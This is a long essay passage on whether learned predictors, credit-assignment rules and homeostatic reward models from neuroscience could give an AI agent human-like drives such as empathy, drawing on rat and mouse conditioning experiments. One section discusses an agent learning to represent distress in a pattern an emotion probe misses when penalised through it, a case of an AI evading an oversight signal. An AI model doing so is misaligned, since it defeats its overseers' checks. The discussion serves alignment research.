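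If the detector keeps learning, the filter corrupts it. On the first tearful call, the agent understands that she is upset and the detector outputs 1, but the camera's signal is 0. Under the learning rule from the spider example, with a learning speed of ½, the output on such calls falls to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. The agent still knows that she is unhappy, but it has almost stopped minding, and it may start recommending the filter to other people. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once somebody optimizes for it.

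If the engineers freeze the detector before the first of these calls, it correctly continues to output 1. But it is tuned to the agent's activity at the end of that year, and the agent keeps learning. If learning rotates the direction that represents distress by an angle θ, the detector's output shrinks in proportion to cos θ, to 0.87 at 30 degrees, 0.5 at 60, and 0 at 90. Another concept might also move into the old direction. For example, once the agent has learned to tell grief from stage tears, the detector might respond only to the stage tears.

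Byrnes finds both outcomes intuitively unacceptable and says he has thought about them repeatedly without reaching a conclusion. Values more generally pose a related dilemma. If nothing locks in the view that torture is bad, nobody can predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. Locking it in would rule out moral growth and might produce something brittle. If he has to choose, he mostly favors continued learning, because people already live that way and a capable AI could use foresight to protect the values it cares about. Using the AI only as an adviser at first would postpone only some of the changes, since philosophical reflection alone can change the concepts an agent thinks with.

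Little is known about how quickly such directions move in real networks. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same probes to their model before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The before and after readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. But the researchers assumed that the directions had kept their meaning and did not measure whether the directions had moved. An agent that learned for years might also change far more than a model does in post-training.

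The brain seems to avoid part of the dilemma if, as Byrnes thinks, the predictor behind sympathy learns only from the child's own feelings. The predictor can then keep up with changes in her cortex, and a filter on her aunt's face cannot corrupt it. But she may misjudge people who feel things differently from her. An AI with nothing like bodily feelings would lack this source of correct answers, which is an argument for imitating biology.

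### Probes and reward models as attachments

Engineers already have two tools that do part of the learned predictor's job. One is the probe. The other is a *reward model*, a network that reads an answer and gives it a score. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. If A scores 2 points more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 88 percent of the time. Like the brain's predictors, both tools turn unlabeled activity into a number that other machinery can use.

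| | Learned predictor in the brain (Byrnes's account) | Probe | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Activity in the cortex | Activity inside the agent's network | The agent's answer |
| Source of correct answers | Innate reactions, such as pain | Examples labeled by engineers | People's choices between answers |
| When it learns | Throughout life, with pauses | Usually once | When developers collect new choices |
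| What directs it to people | Innate detectors and involuntary attention | Nothing built in | Nothing built in |
| Characteristic failure | The person avoids thinking about the sufferer | It responds to an accident of its examples | It favors answers that only look good |

Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had, even when the speaker hid it. On held-out examples from five kinds of dialogue, its accuracy ranged from 39 to 83 percent, compared with about 7 percent by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that triggered it most strongly had little emotional content. Anyone who had trusted the test results and attached a reward to that probe would have been rewarding something close to noise.

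Changes inside the agent affect a reward model less, because it reads only the answer. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish an honest answer from one that only seems honest to the people who judged the examples, which is the problem of Hugh again.

Even a good probe might stop working once it is used for reward. Sofroniew and colleagues added the emotion directions by hand, whereas a drive would have to base rewards on them, and the network would learn from those rewards. Suppose the agent is penalized whenever the probe detects the aunt's distress. It could learn to comfort her or to represent her distress in a pattern that the probe misses. Backpropagation might well produce the second result if the penalty can change the layers that the probe reads. People also avoid thinking about suffering, but a cry from the next room still grabs their attention. A network has no such interruption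 unless engineers build one.

The engineers could prevent the penalty from adjusting those layers, so that the layers learn only by predicting what happens next. The agent would then gain nothing by hiding the aunt's distress from the probe. But its concept of distress would still change as its predictions improved, so the engineers would have to decide whether to keep retraining the probe, and on whose labels.

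## Conditioning experiments and learning rules: how credit assignment selects what is valued

Even when a drive responds to the right concept, its reward usually follows several events, and the learner could come to value any of them. When the aunt smiles, the child may have just told a joke, dropped a spoon and smelled soup. Credit assignment determines which of these the smile makes more attractive. Experiments on rats show how selective this process can be and how much it can differ between individuals.

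### Which cue gets the blame for an illness

In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave thirsty rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at every lick. They then made some of the rats ill with X-rays or lithium chloride, and gave others an electric shock to the feet. Later they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. His team then repeated the experiment with hungry rats, using the size and taste of food pellets as the cues. Shock made the rats avoid pellets of a particular size, and illness made them avoid pellets with a particular taste.

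The reversal rules out the simplest explanations. If rats just noticed tastes more than lights, the shocked rats would have avoided the taste too. But Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that the original experiment had no control groups, so the rats might not have learned a connection. A recent shock might make a rat wary of any light or noise, and a recent illness might make it wary of any taste. Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects exist but soon pass. A shock given five minutes before the test had no such effect.

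Miller and Domjan then ran a version that removed the problem. Each rat had one trial, in which licking produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed by lithium, a shock or a harmless injection. The next day, the rats that had received lithium got a shock and the shocked rats got lithium, so both groups had experienced the same illness and pain overall. On the sixth day, the rats almost completely avoided the light if it had preceded shock and the taste if it had preceded illness. They showed no sign of having learned to associate the light with illness or the taste with shock. One-day-old rat pups gave similar results when the researchers used the feel of cardboard instead of the light, so rats are unlikely to learn the bias from experience. Domjan counts surprisingly few studies of the full comparison, fewer than a dozen, although the effect appears in most textbooks.

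The small reward predictor from the discussion of empathy would split an illness worth −10 equally between the two cues, assigning −5 to the taste and −5 to the light. A machine with an exact copy of the rat's nausea and this learning rule would come to dislike lights unrelated to its illness. This comparison is a calculation rather than an experimental result, because Garcia and Koelling varied the punishment but not the learner. Still, it shows how two learners could develop different aversions from the same drive and the same meal.

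Eelen reports in *Classical Conditioning* (2018, translated from a 1980 chapter) that rats have learned taste aversions when the illness came 24 hours after the taste, a far longer delay than most conditioning allows. In other ways, taste aversion follows the ordinary rules, including *blocking*. If a light already predicts a shock, an animal learns little about a tone that is later added to the light, because the shock is no longer a surprise. Similarly, Rudy, Iwens and Best found that rats that had learned to expect nausea in a black cage did not then associate the nausea with a taste they met there. So an ordinary error-driven rule might explain much of the effect if the speed of learning depended on the pair, fast for taste with illness and slow for light with illness. An engineer could copy those speeds, but only if she knew that they mattered, and a list of drives would not include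 them.

Eelen also retells a story about the psychologist Martin Seligman, who fell ill after a dinner of filet mignon with béarnaise sauce. Seligman later learned that he had caught the flu, but he still couldn't stand the sauce, whereas the child's interest in the aunt's car ended when she sold it. Eelen says the sauce had acquired a bad flavor of its own rather than becoming a warning of nausea. Miller's rats fit this description. Rats that had once been ill after tasting saccharin gaped and wiped their chins when he put it directly into their mouths, whereas rats that heard a noise they associated with shock froze. Credit assignment may therefore affect whether an animal learns a prediction, which new information can cancel, or a lasting like or dislike.

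### Rats that want the lever

*A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (Flagel, Clark and colleagues, 2011) came closer to comparing different learners with the same reward. A lit lever slid into a rat's cage for 8 seconds. When it withdrew, a banana-flavored pellet dropped into a tray elsewhere on the same wall, whatever the rat had done. Each session had 25 of these pairings, and there were up to 12 sessions.

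The rats came from two lines bred over about 20 generations for how actively they explored a new place. Rats from the active line learned to rush to the lever and handle it, and went to the tray only when the lever retracted, a behavior called *sign-tracking*. Rats from the other line learned to go to the tray as soon as the lever appeared, which is called *goal-tracking*. Both lines learned at about the same rate, so the lever predicted food equally well for both.

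A further test measured how much the rats wanted the lever itself. Over 40 minutes without any food, a rat could poke its nose into a hole to make the lever appear for 2 seconds. Both lines did this more than rats for which the lever and food had been unrelated, but the effect was larger in the sign-trackers.

Flagel and colleagues also measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region important for motivation, in five rats of each line. In the sign-trackers, the response to the lever grew with training and the response to the food shrank. In the goal-trackers, neither changed much. Ordinary rats that adopted one style or the other showed the same patterns, which suggests that breeding alone does not explain them. The researchers then gave rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors during seven sessions and tested them without it in the eighth. The sign-trackers had not learned their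 response. The goal-trackers behaved as if they had trained without the drug, so they had learned about the food even while the drug kept them from showing it.

Later work makes the contrast less sharp. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (2019) used drugs that block one type of dopamine receptor at a time. Both styles of learning needed the D1 type, so it is too strong to say that goal-tracking doesn't need dopamine. Only sign-tracking also needed the D2 type. The individual differences seem to start early. In *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns* (2019), the accumbens response to food fell during the first session only in future sign-trackers, and the size of the fall accounted for about a third of the variation in the rats' eventual style.

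If the aunt always smiled just before she brought out the biscuits, one child might come to love the smile and another might start looking toward the biscuit tin. An observer who knew only that both children liked biscuits could not predict which child would do which. The rats differed in this way, and they are the closest thing in animal research to a case of the same reward producing different values.

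Two doubts remain about whether the difference is one of values. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* (2019) reports that several studies found sign-trackers keep responding more than goal-trackers when the food loses its appeal, as expected if they valued the lever for itself, but that another study disputes this. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* (2012) describes a cue's pull as its learned value multiplied by the animal's current drive, in which case a full stomach should weaken that pull.

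The other doubt is whether the two kinds of rat differ in how they learn or in their drives. The active line was more sensitive to drugs that mimic dopamine and released more dopamine in response to rewards before training began. If dopamine carries the reward signal, the same pellet may have produced a different reward in each line. Flagel and colleagues found that ordinary rats with similar starting levels still split into the two styles. This makes a difference in learning more likely but does not prove it.

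### Four learning rules

Engineers can write down exactly how a machine assigns credit. The most common rule for learning estimated values uses the *temporal-difference error*, the surprise signal of an actor-critic system:

δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α·δₜ

Here sₜ is the learner's situation at step t, V is the learner's estimate of a situation's value, and rₜ₊₁ is the reward it receives as it moves to the next situation. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves for a given error. The error δₜ is positive when things turn out better than the learner had estimated.

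This rule changes only the situation that the learner has just left. An *eligibility trace* e(s) lets the same error reach earlier situations as well. It is a fading record of where the learner has been:

eₜ(s) = γ·λ·eₜ₋₁(s) + (1 if s is the current situation, otherwise 0)

V(s) ← V(s) + α·δₜ·eₜ(s), for every situation s

The new symbol λ, also between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the record fades. With λ = 0, the rule is the same as the one-step rule. A *full-return* learner instead waits until the end and moves every estimate toward the total reward G that followed:

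V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α·(Gₜ − V(sₜ))

Suppose the child goes into the kitchen (A), offers to help (B), and then gets a smile, which counts as a reward of 1. All estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). Going from A to B produces no error, because both estimates are 0. The smile after B produces an error of 1. The one-step learner raises B to 0.1 and leaves A at 0. For the learner with λ = 0.9, the trace for A has faded to 0.9 when the smile arrives, so A rises to 0.09 and B to 0.1. The full-return learner raises both to 0.1. After the same experience, only the one-step learner gives the kitchen no value, while the other two value it as much as helping, or nearly so.

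A brain would need a version of these rules that works at single connections. In a *local rule gated by dopamine*, each connection keeps its own trace:

eᵢⱼ ← κ·eᵢⱼ + xᵢ·yⱼ

Δwᵢⱼ = η·D·eᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j, and xᵢ and yⱼ are the two neurons' activities. The trace eᵢⱼ grows when the neurons are active together and fades at a rate set by κ. D is the amount of dopamine above or below its usual level, and η is the learning rate. Every term is local to the connection except dopamine, which reaches many connections at once.

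The policy gradient is the formula in which reward moves a network toward the action it has just taken, Δθ = α·G·∇ log π(a | s), with G now standing for the whole reward that followed. Backpropagation supplies the gradient ∇. It works out a sensitivity gⱼ for each unit j, starting with the units k in the layer after it:

gⱼ = f′(zⱼ)·Σₖ wⱼₖ·gₖ

Δwᵢⱼ = α·G·xᵢ·gⱼ

The term f′(zⱼ) is the slope of unit j's response to its total input zⱼ. The sensitivity gⱼ measures how much more likely the action would have been if unit j had received slightly more input. So the local rule strengthens a connection if the receiving neuron was active, whereas the policy gradient strengthens it if more activity there would have favored the action.

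Suppose the child has two thoughts when she tells a joke: that her aunt likes puns and that it is raining. Each thought has an activity of 1, receives one input of 1, and responds to that input with a slope of 1. The thought about puns connects to the decision to joke with a strength of 2, and the thought about rain with a strength of 0. The chance of joking was 50 percent, the smile is worth 1, and both learning speeds are 0.1. The connections then change as follows.

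| Connection | Local rule | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the thought about puns | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Input to the thought about rain | +0.1 | 0 |
| Thought about puns to the decision | +0.1 | +0.05 |
| Thought about rain to the decision | +0.1 | +0.05 |

With the local rule, the child will think about rain more readily next time. With the policy gradient she won't, but thinking about rain will still make her slightly more inclined to joke, because a stronger connection from that thought would have made the joke she told more likely. Backpropagation is more selective than the local rule, but it can still credit a thought that was only there by coincidence.

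### Which differences last

In the kitchen example, the differences between the three learners disappear with practice, as the estimate for A catches up with the estimate for B. B's estimate is the same for all three, at 0.10 after one round, 0.65 after 10 and 0.99 after 50.

| Estimate for A | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 0 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Trace of 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
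| Full return | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

Learners with different rules eventually reach the same estimates if each situation has its own estimate, the world stays the same, and the learner keeps visiting every situation. The choice of rule then affects only how long learning takes. Few of the situations that people care about meet these conditions.

Learners may not get enough experience for early differences in credit to disappear. After 10 rounds, the one-step learner would leave the kitchen for anything it estimated at 0.4, while the other two would stay. If it left, it would have fewer chances to find out that it was wrong. The early differences can therefore lead to different experience, which can preserve them. Ending a network's training after 10 rounds would also preserve them.

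Shared features can make the disagreement permanent. Suppose the learner estimates the values of both A and B with a single weight w, multiplied by how much attention the aunt is paying, which is 1 in the kitchen (A) and 2 when the child offers to help (B). Both values should be 1, but no single weight can make both correct. With a small enough learning rate and unlimited experience, the one-step learner settles at w = 2/3 and the full-return learner at w = 0.6. If offered something worth 0.63 in place of the kitchen, the one-step learner would stay and the full-return learner would leave, and more practice would not change either choice. Real networks also share weights among situations, though they have far more of both.

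Differences between learners can also stay hidden until something new happens. Two learners may agree about every situation in their past but have learned to do so through different connections, like the child for whom rain has become a reason to joke. They could then disagree the first time rain comes with bad news.

All of these numbers are estimates of value, though, and the formulas do not explain how a high estimate turns into caring about something for its own sake. Seligman's aversion to the sauce and the sign-tracking rats make that step plausible.

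### Is dopamine a prediction error?

Whether this matters for a machine with human drives depends partly on which rule the brain uses. In the standard account, dopamine carries a temporal-difference error. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) reports that when monkeys did a task with several steps, the activity of their dopamine cells closely matched the difference between the sum of future rewards and the animals' prediction of it. That match could be a coincidence, so Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used light to activate rats' dopamine cells as a reward arrived, imitating the surprise that blocking removes. When the rats later met the cue, they sought the reward more.

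Other findings fit less well. The review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) notes that goal-tracking rats learn that the lever predicts food, but their dopamine response doesn't shift from the food to the lever. If dopamine were purely a prediction error, the response should shift in both kinds of rat. Kendig and Bradfield (2022), in *Association learning*, discuss evidence that rats also need dopamine to learn about a cue that comes *after* a reward. In the kitchen example, none of the rules would credit something that appears only after the smile ends.

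Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed a different role. In their model, an animal that receives a reward looks back for its cause. It learns how often the cue came before the reward, p(c | r), and converts this into how often the reward follows the cue, by Bayes' rule:

p(r | c) = p(c | r) · p(r) / p(c)

where p(r) and p(c) are the overall frequencies of reward and cue. If the aunt whistles before each of the day's 6 biscuits, then p(c | r) = 1. If she whistled 24 times in all, the chance of a biscuit after a whistle is 1 × 6/24, or 0.25.

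Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested a consequence of the model. They played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone and then gave them a drop of sugar water. One group waited about 60 seconds between trials and had 50 trials a day. The other waited about 600 seconds and had 6. The mice with short waits needed 94 pairings on average before they began to lick at the tone, and the mice with long waits needed 8.8. Since the long waits were ten times as long, both groups took roughly an hour and a half of training, so giving mice a tenth as many rewards in the same time did not slow their learning.

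The model explains this because it updates p(c | r) only when a reward arrives but updates the overall frequencies all the time. Both have to cover the same stretch of the past, so each reward has to count for more when rewards are rare. The pattern held for waits from 30 to 600 seconds. It weakened at an hour, when the mice needed 3.6 pairings rather than the 1.3 the formula predicted. Burke and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations. For example, mice that had only 6 trials a day but waited just 60 seconds between them learned as slowly as mice that had 50 a day. None of the temporal-difference models they tried reproduced the result, and even a version whose learning rate they scaled by hand fitted only approximately. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) also argue that learning depends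 on how much a cue reveals about when the reward will come, rather than on counting pairings.

The standard account has also gained new support. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) describes a loop between the accumbens and the dopamine cells. Dopamine strengthens the accumbens cells' responses to whatever stimulus has just occurred, and those cells drive the dopamine cells in a pattern close to γ·V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁), the part of the temporal-difference error that compares successive estimates. This evidence concerns wiring, while Burke and colleagues' evidence mostly concerns how fast behavior changes. Both could be right if the circuit computes a temporal-difference error and something else adjusts how much is learned from each error. But a model that combined them would still have to explain the goal-trackers.

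For a machine, the spacing result matters more than the name of the theory. If the mouse rule extends to children, an aunt who visits once a month might influence a child about as much as an aunt who lives in the house. An artificial learner with a fixed learning rate would learn far more from the live-in aunt, who smiles at it every hour. The mice also seemed to track different rewards partly separately. When Burke and colleagues gave extra chocolate milk between the trials with sugar water, the mice needed about 12 pairings to learn, rather than the roughly 27 expected if every reward had counted equally. Many artificial agents receive a single score that adds all rewards together. If such an agent's learning rate depended on how often reward came, frequent food could change how fast it learned from rare affection.

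Different parts of the brain also predict reward over different time horizons. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) found prediction errors with different time horizons in three regions of the rat striatum, which includes the accumbens. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, link a slow rise in dopamine before some rewards to the timescale of the animal's surroundings. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, had already shown how a mixture of horizons could affect choices by modeling an agent as many small learners, each with its own discount factor.

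A mixture of two discount factors shows the effect. Suppose half the small learners have γ = 0.5, half have γ = 0.99, and the agent averages their estimates. One biscuit now is worth 1, and 1.3 biscuits one step later are worth 0.97, so the agent takes the one biscuit. If both offers are ten steps further away, they are worth 0.45 and 0.58, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. Once the smaller offer is available immediately, the agent switches to it. A learner with one fixed discount factor never reverses a choice in this way. Giving in to temptation is a human trait, and here it comes entirely from the learner, since the reward for biscuits is the same throughout.

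The world model may also help assign credit. Bernklau, Righetti and colleagues (2024), in *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice*, changed the rules of a task without signaling the change. The mice discarded what they had learned, and their dopamine signals followed the connections they seemed to believe in. Deserno, Moran and colleagues (2021), in *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference*, concluded that dopamine helps people work out afterward which earlier event deserves the credit. A child who tells a joke and sees her aunt smile may give the joke no credit if she later realizes that her aunt was smiling at the dog, but a learner with a worse model of the scene would credit the joke.

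### Does the cortex use backpropagation?

Dopamine reaches many cells at once, so it cannot signal how each connection in the cortex contributed to an error. Some other mechanism has to do that, and researchers disagree about whether it resembles backpropagation.

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue for a different principle, *prospective configuration*, in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*. Backpropagation computes how to change the connections, and the network's activity changes as a result. In prospective configuration, the activity first settles into the pattern that learning should produce, and the connections then change to make that pattern permanent. Beren Millidge, one of the paper's authors, also argued that empathy arises by default.

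A tiny network shows why the order could matter. The sound of the aunt's car activates one unit, the thought of her visit, which predicts both her voice and the smell of baking. All three connections have a strength of 1, so the network predicts the voice and the smell at 1 each. Today she has lost her voice, but the smell is there. Backpropagation weakens the connection from the thought to the voice, but also the one from the car to the thought, which lowers the prediction for the smell as well. By the time the predicted voice has dropped to 0.85, the predicted smell has dropped to 0.92, even though the original prediction for the smell was correct.

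Now suppose the thought first settles at 2/3, the level that minimizes the total squared mismatch with the car, the missing voice and the smell. The connections then change to fit, and the connection to the smell grows a little to make up for the weaker thought. When the expected voice has fallen to 0.85, the expected smell of baking is still 0.97.

If brains learn like this, a disappointment about one thing would do less damage to what a person has learned about other things. A child whose aunt stopped praising her might still care about her aunt, whereas in a network trained by backpropagation, losing the praise might weaken the concern too. This is speculative because it extends a model of predictions to values. Engineers could also reduce the damage in other ways, such as replaying old experiences.

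On the opposing view, brains approximate backpropagation, and the objections concern details that a realistic circuit could get around. One objection is that backpropagation needs separate phases for processing input and for learning, and has to store activity between them. Another is that it assumes learning signals don't change what neurons are doing, although in real brains they visibly do. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) presents a model of the cortex in which dedicated neurons carry the errors and learning never switches off. One setting controls how strongly the errors push on the other neurons. When the push is weak, the model learns much as backpropagation does. When it is strong, the neurons move toward a target activity and their connections change accordingly.

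That setting makes the disagreement look less like a choice between two kinds of learner, because a brain could be close to backpropagation in some regions or at some moments and further from it in others. The model is still a proposal. Measurements could distinguish it from its rivals, but the evidence so far doesn't establish which rule the human cortex uses. If the backpropagation view is right, one of the most often cited differences between brains and artificial networks would shrink, but the rat's unequal treatment of tastes and lights and the mouse's response to spacing would remain.

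### From levers to other people

No published study appears to link a difference in learning rule to a difference in moral or social values. The animals in these experiments learned about pellets, sugar water, illness and shock. Nobody has shown that a sign-tracking rat treats its companions differently from a goal-tracking one, or that the spacing of kind acts affects a child's kindness the way the spacing of rewards affects a mouse's licking. Researchers can at least change only the learning rule in a simulated agent, which is impossible in an animal.

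An animal experiment could still partly test this. Rats will free a trapped rat they feel friendly toward. Researchers could use food to sort rats into sign-trackers and goal-trackers, then present a lever each time a trapped companion is about to go free. Afterward, each rat could choose between making the lever appear and opening its companion's door. If the sign-trackers chose the lever more often, this would suggest that they prefer the signal of a companion's release to the release itself. The two groups might also differ in impulsiveness or in how much they like company, so researchers would need to measure both before training.

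## Experiments and models of bodily needs

Garcia and Koelling used thirsty rats, and Burke and colleagues used thirsty mice, because an animal that has just drunk its fill will do little for more water. The learning rules for estimated value leave out this effect of thirst and take the reward as given, so a drop of sugar water could be worth the same on every trial. Many artificial agents work this way, such as a game-playing program that earns as many points for its thousandth coin as for its first.

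The reward from a bodily drive depends on the state of the body. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the example of seawater, which tastes nasty until a person is short of sodium. Once a bodily drive is satisfied, more of the same thing is worth nothing or becomes unpleasant. The body's needs also compete, so a very thirsty person cares less about food.

### Reward as a return to a set point

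Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put all of this into one formula. They describe the body as a list of variables, such as temperature and blood sugar. Variable i has a present level hᵢ and a set point hᵢ\*, the level that the body tries to maintain. The drive level D measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

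D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H stands for all the present levels together, and the exponents n and m control how steeply D rises as the levels move away from their set points. If an outcome such as a meal changes the levels by K, its reward is the reduction in D:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

If there is only one variable, with n = 4 and m = 2, D is the squared distance from the set point. Suppose the set point is 10 and a snack adds 2 units.

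| Level before the snack | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same snack goes from very rewarding to slightly unpleasant. Social drives may work this way too. If loneliness resembles hunger, as in the theory Tomova describes, a child who has spent all day with her aunt will want less of her company by evening. But an agent that scores a point for every smile would keep seeking smiles, however many it had already received.

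Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1, which makes the value of meeting one need depend on the others. Suppose the hungry agent at level 4 is also 8 units short of water. The snack then lowers D from √(6⁴ + 8⁴), or about 73.4, to about 66.0, so thirst cuts the snack's value from 20 to about 7.5. Drinking 2 units of water would be worth about 22.5. With n = 2 and m = 1, D would still be the squared distance for a single need, but the snack would be worth 20 however thirsty the agent was. Requiring n > m > 1 also makes the agent cautious. At level 4, with no other need, 2 units of food for certain are worth 20, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing is worth only 16 on average.

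They also proved that an agent that maximizes its total reward will keep its body as close to the set points as it can, provided that it discounts future rewards. In discrete steps, the reason is a line of algebra:

Σₜ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)·Σₜ γᵗDₜ₊₁

The left side is the total discounted reward. The agent cannot change its starting point D₀, so it can increase the total only by keeping later values of D low. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the first D minus the last, whatever happens in between. An agent at level 4 could eat until it reaches 10, for a reward of 36. It could also starve itself down to 0 first, for −64, and then eat until it reaches 10, for +100, which also totals 36. With γ = 0.9, starving first earns only 26, so the agent has no reason to make itself hungry to get a larger reward from eating.

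The proof also requires an animal's estimates of K to be right on average. The animal bases these estimates on taste and smell because it can't wait for digestion to find out what a meal did for it. Saccharin breaks this condition because it tastes sweet but contains no calories. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to use a key that delivered water to the mouth, but showed no interest in one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Copying a drive would therefore require copying these estimates too. If a drive for company relied on the sound of a voice, a recording might satisfy it.

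The model can explain behavior that looks wasteful at first. An injection of alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature. When a cue came before each daily injection, the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance, which moves the body away from its set point for a while but reduces the total deviation. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* later extended the model with an account of how the brain might adjust learned values to bodily need, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applied the theory to dopamine and the appetite for salt.

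### The salt lever

Experiments with salt also provide the best evidence that a need can change the value of something at once, without new learning. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes one such experiment. A metal lever slid into a rat's cage with a sound, and a tube then squirted water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the 12 rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

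The researchers then injected drugs that imitate the brain's signals of a severe salt shortage, which laboratory rats normally never experience. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They treated the other two levers as before, so the drugs had not simply made them more eager. Sign-trackers and goal-trackers reacted alike. Once the rats' salt balance had recovered, the salt lever attracted them less, although they had not tasted such salty water again.

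Stored estimates of past reward cannot produce this behavior. Suppose every squirt brought a reward of −4, and the learner's estimate for the lever settled at −4. The injection changes the body but not the stored estimate, so the learner still avoids the lever. If the salt is now worth +4 and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate rises to −3.2 after one new taste and becomes positive only after the seventh, whereas the rats had not yet had any new tastes. Adding bodily state as an input would not be enough either, because the learner has never been short of salt and so has had no chance to learn what that input means.

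Planning ahead does not solve the problem by itself. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that a planner that values outcomes from memory would also stay away, since all its memories of intense saltiness are bad. They conclude that the rats must have predicted the salt separately from how good or bad it had been, and that the present state of the body then gave this prediction a value. Keramati and Gutkin's formula can assign values in this way. A predicted squirt that adds 2 units of salt has a value of −4 if the rat's salt level is at its set point of 10, and a value of 20 if the level is 4.

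The result also appears with flavors instead of a lever. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), rats that were short of salt drank a bitter or sour liquid that had once contained salt but no longer did, even though they had never tasted salt while short of it.

### A need that failed to change a choice

Rats are not always this adaptable. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes compares the salt result with work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats when thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty strongly preferred the lever. It seems that the first group still had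 to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good when one is thirsty. Byrnes says that when his own children skip a meal, they get grumpy rather than hungry, and are shocked at the first bite by how much they wanted food.

His explanation builds on the learned predictors in his account of the brain. An innate circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem contains the rule that salt is good when the body lacks it. But the circuit gets information about the future only from predictors of imminent bodily events, and he proposes that their signals fade within seconds or after a few intermediate steps. The salt lever stayed out for 8 seconds, and the squirt came just as it withdrew, whereas a rat that wanted sugar water had to press the lever, walk to the dispenser and open a flap.

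In 1992, Balleine noticed that rats trained to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to get the food. Their present need affected the last step but not the earlier one. The flap might have smelled of food, so the experimenters tested the effect of distance more carefully in 1995. They found that rats relied more on past experience of eating in a given state when the outcome was further away. Both results fit Byrnes's proposal, but they do not show that his predictors exist.

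If he is right, an innate drive gives direct value only to what is about to happen, and longer plans depend on what the learner has found out for itself. A lonely child might brighten when her aunt walks in, but she might not think of calling her aunt unless a call had cheered her up before.

### Which machines would approach the lever?

The two experiments distinguish several kinds of learner. Apart from the row for rats, the entries below are predictions based on the reasoning above, and nobody has run these learners through both tests.

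| Learner | Salt lever, first salt shortage | Sugar-water lever, first thirst |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | Approach | No preference |
| Stored estimates only | Avoid | No preference |
| Planner that values outcomes from memory | Avoid | No preference |
| Planner that applies the drive formula to predicted outcomes | Approach | Preference |
| Innate circuit with short-range predictors | Approach | No preference |

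The design with short-range predictors best fits the rats' behavior, but Byrnes already knew both results when he proposed it. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of the planner that applies the drive formula. It learns which outcome each action brings, then calculates that outcome's value from the body's current state. This planner would be more consistent than a rat, because it would act on a thirst it had never had before, however many steps away the water was.

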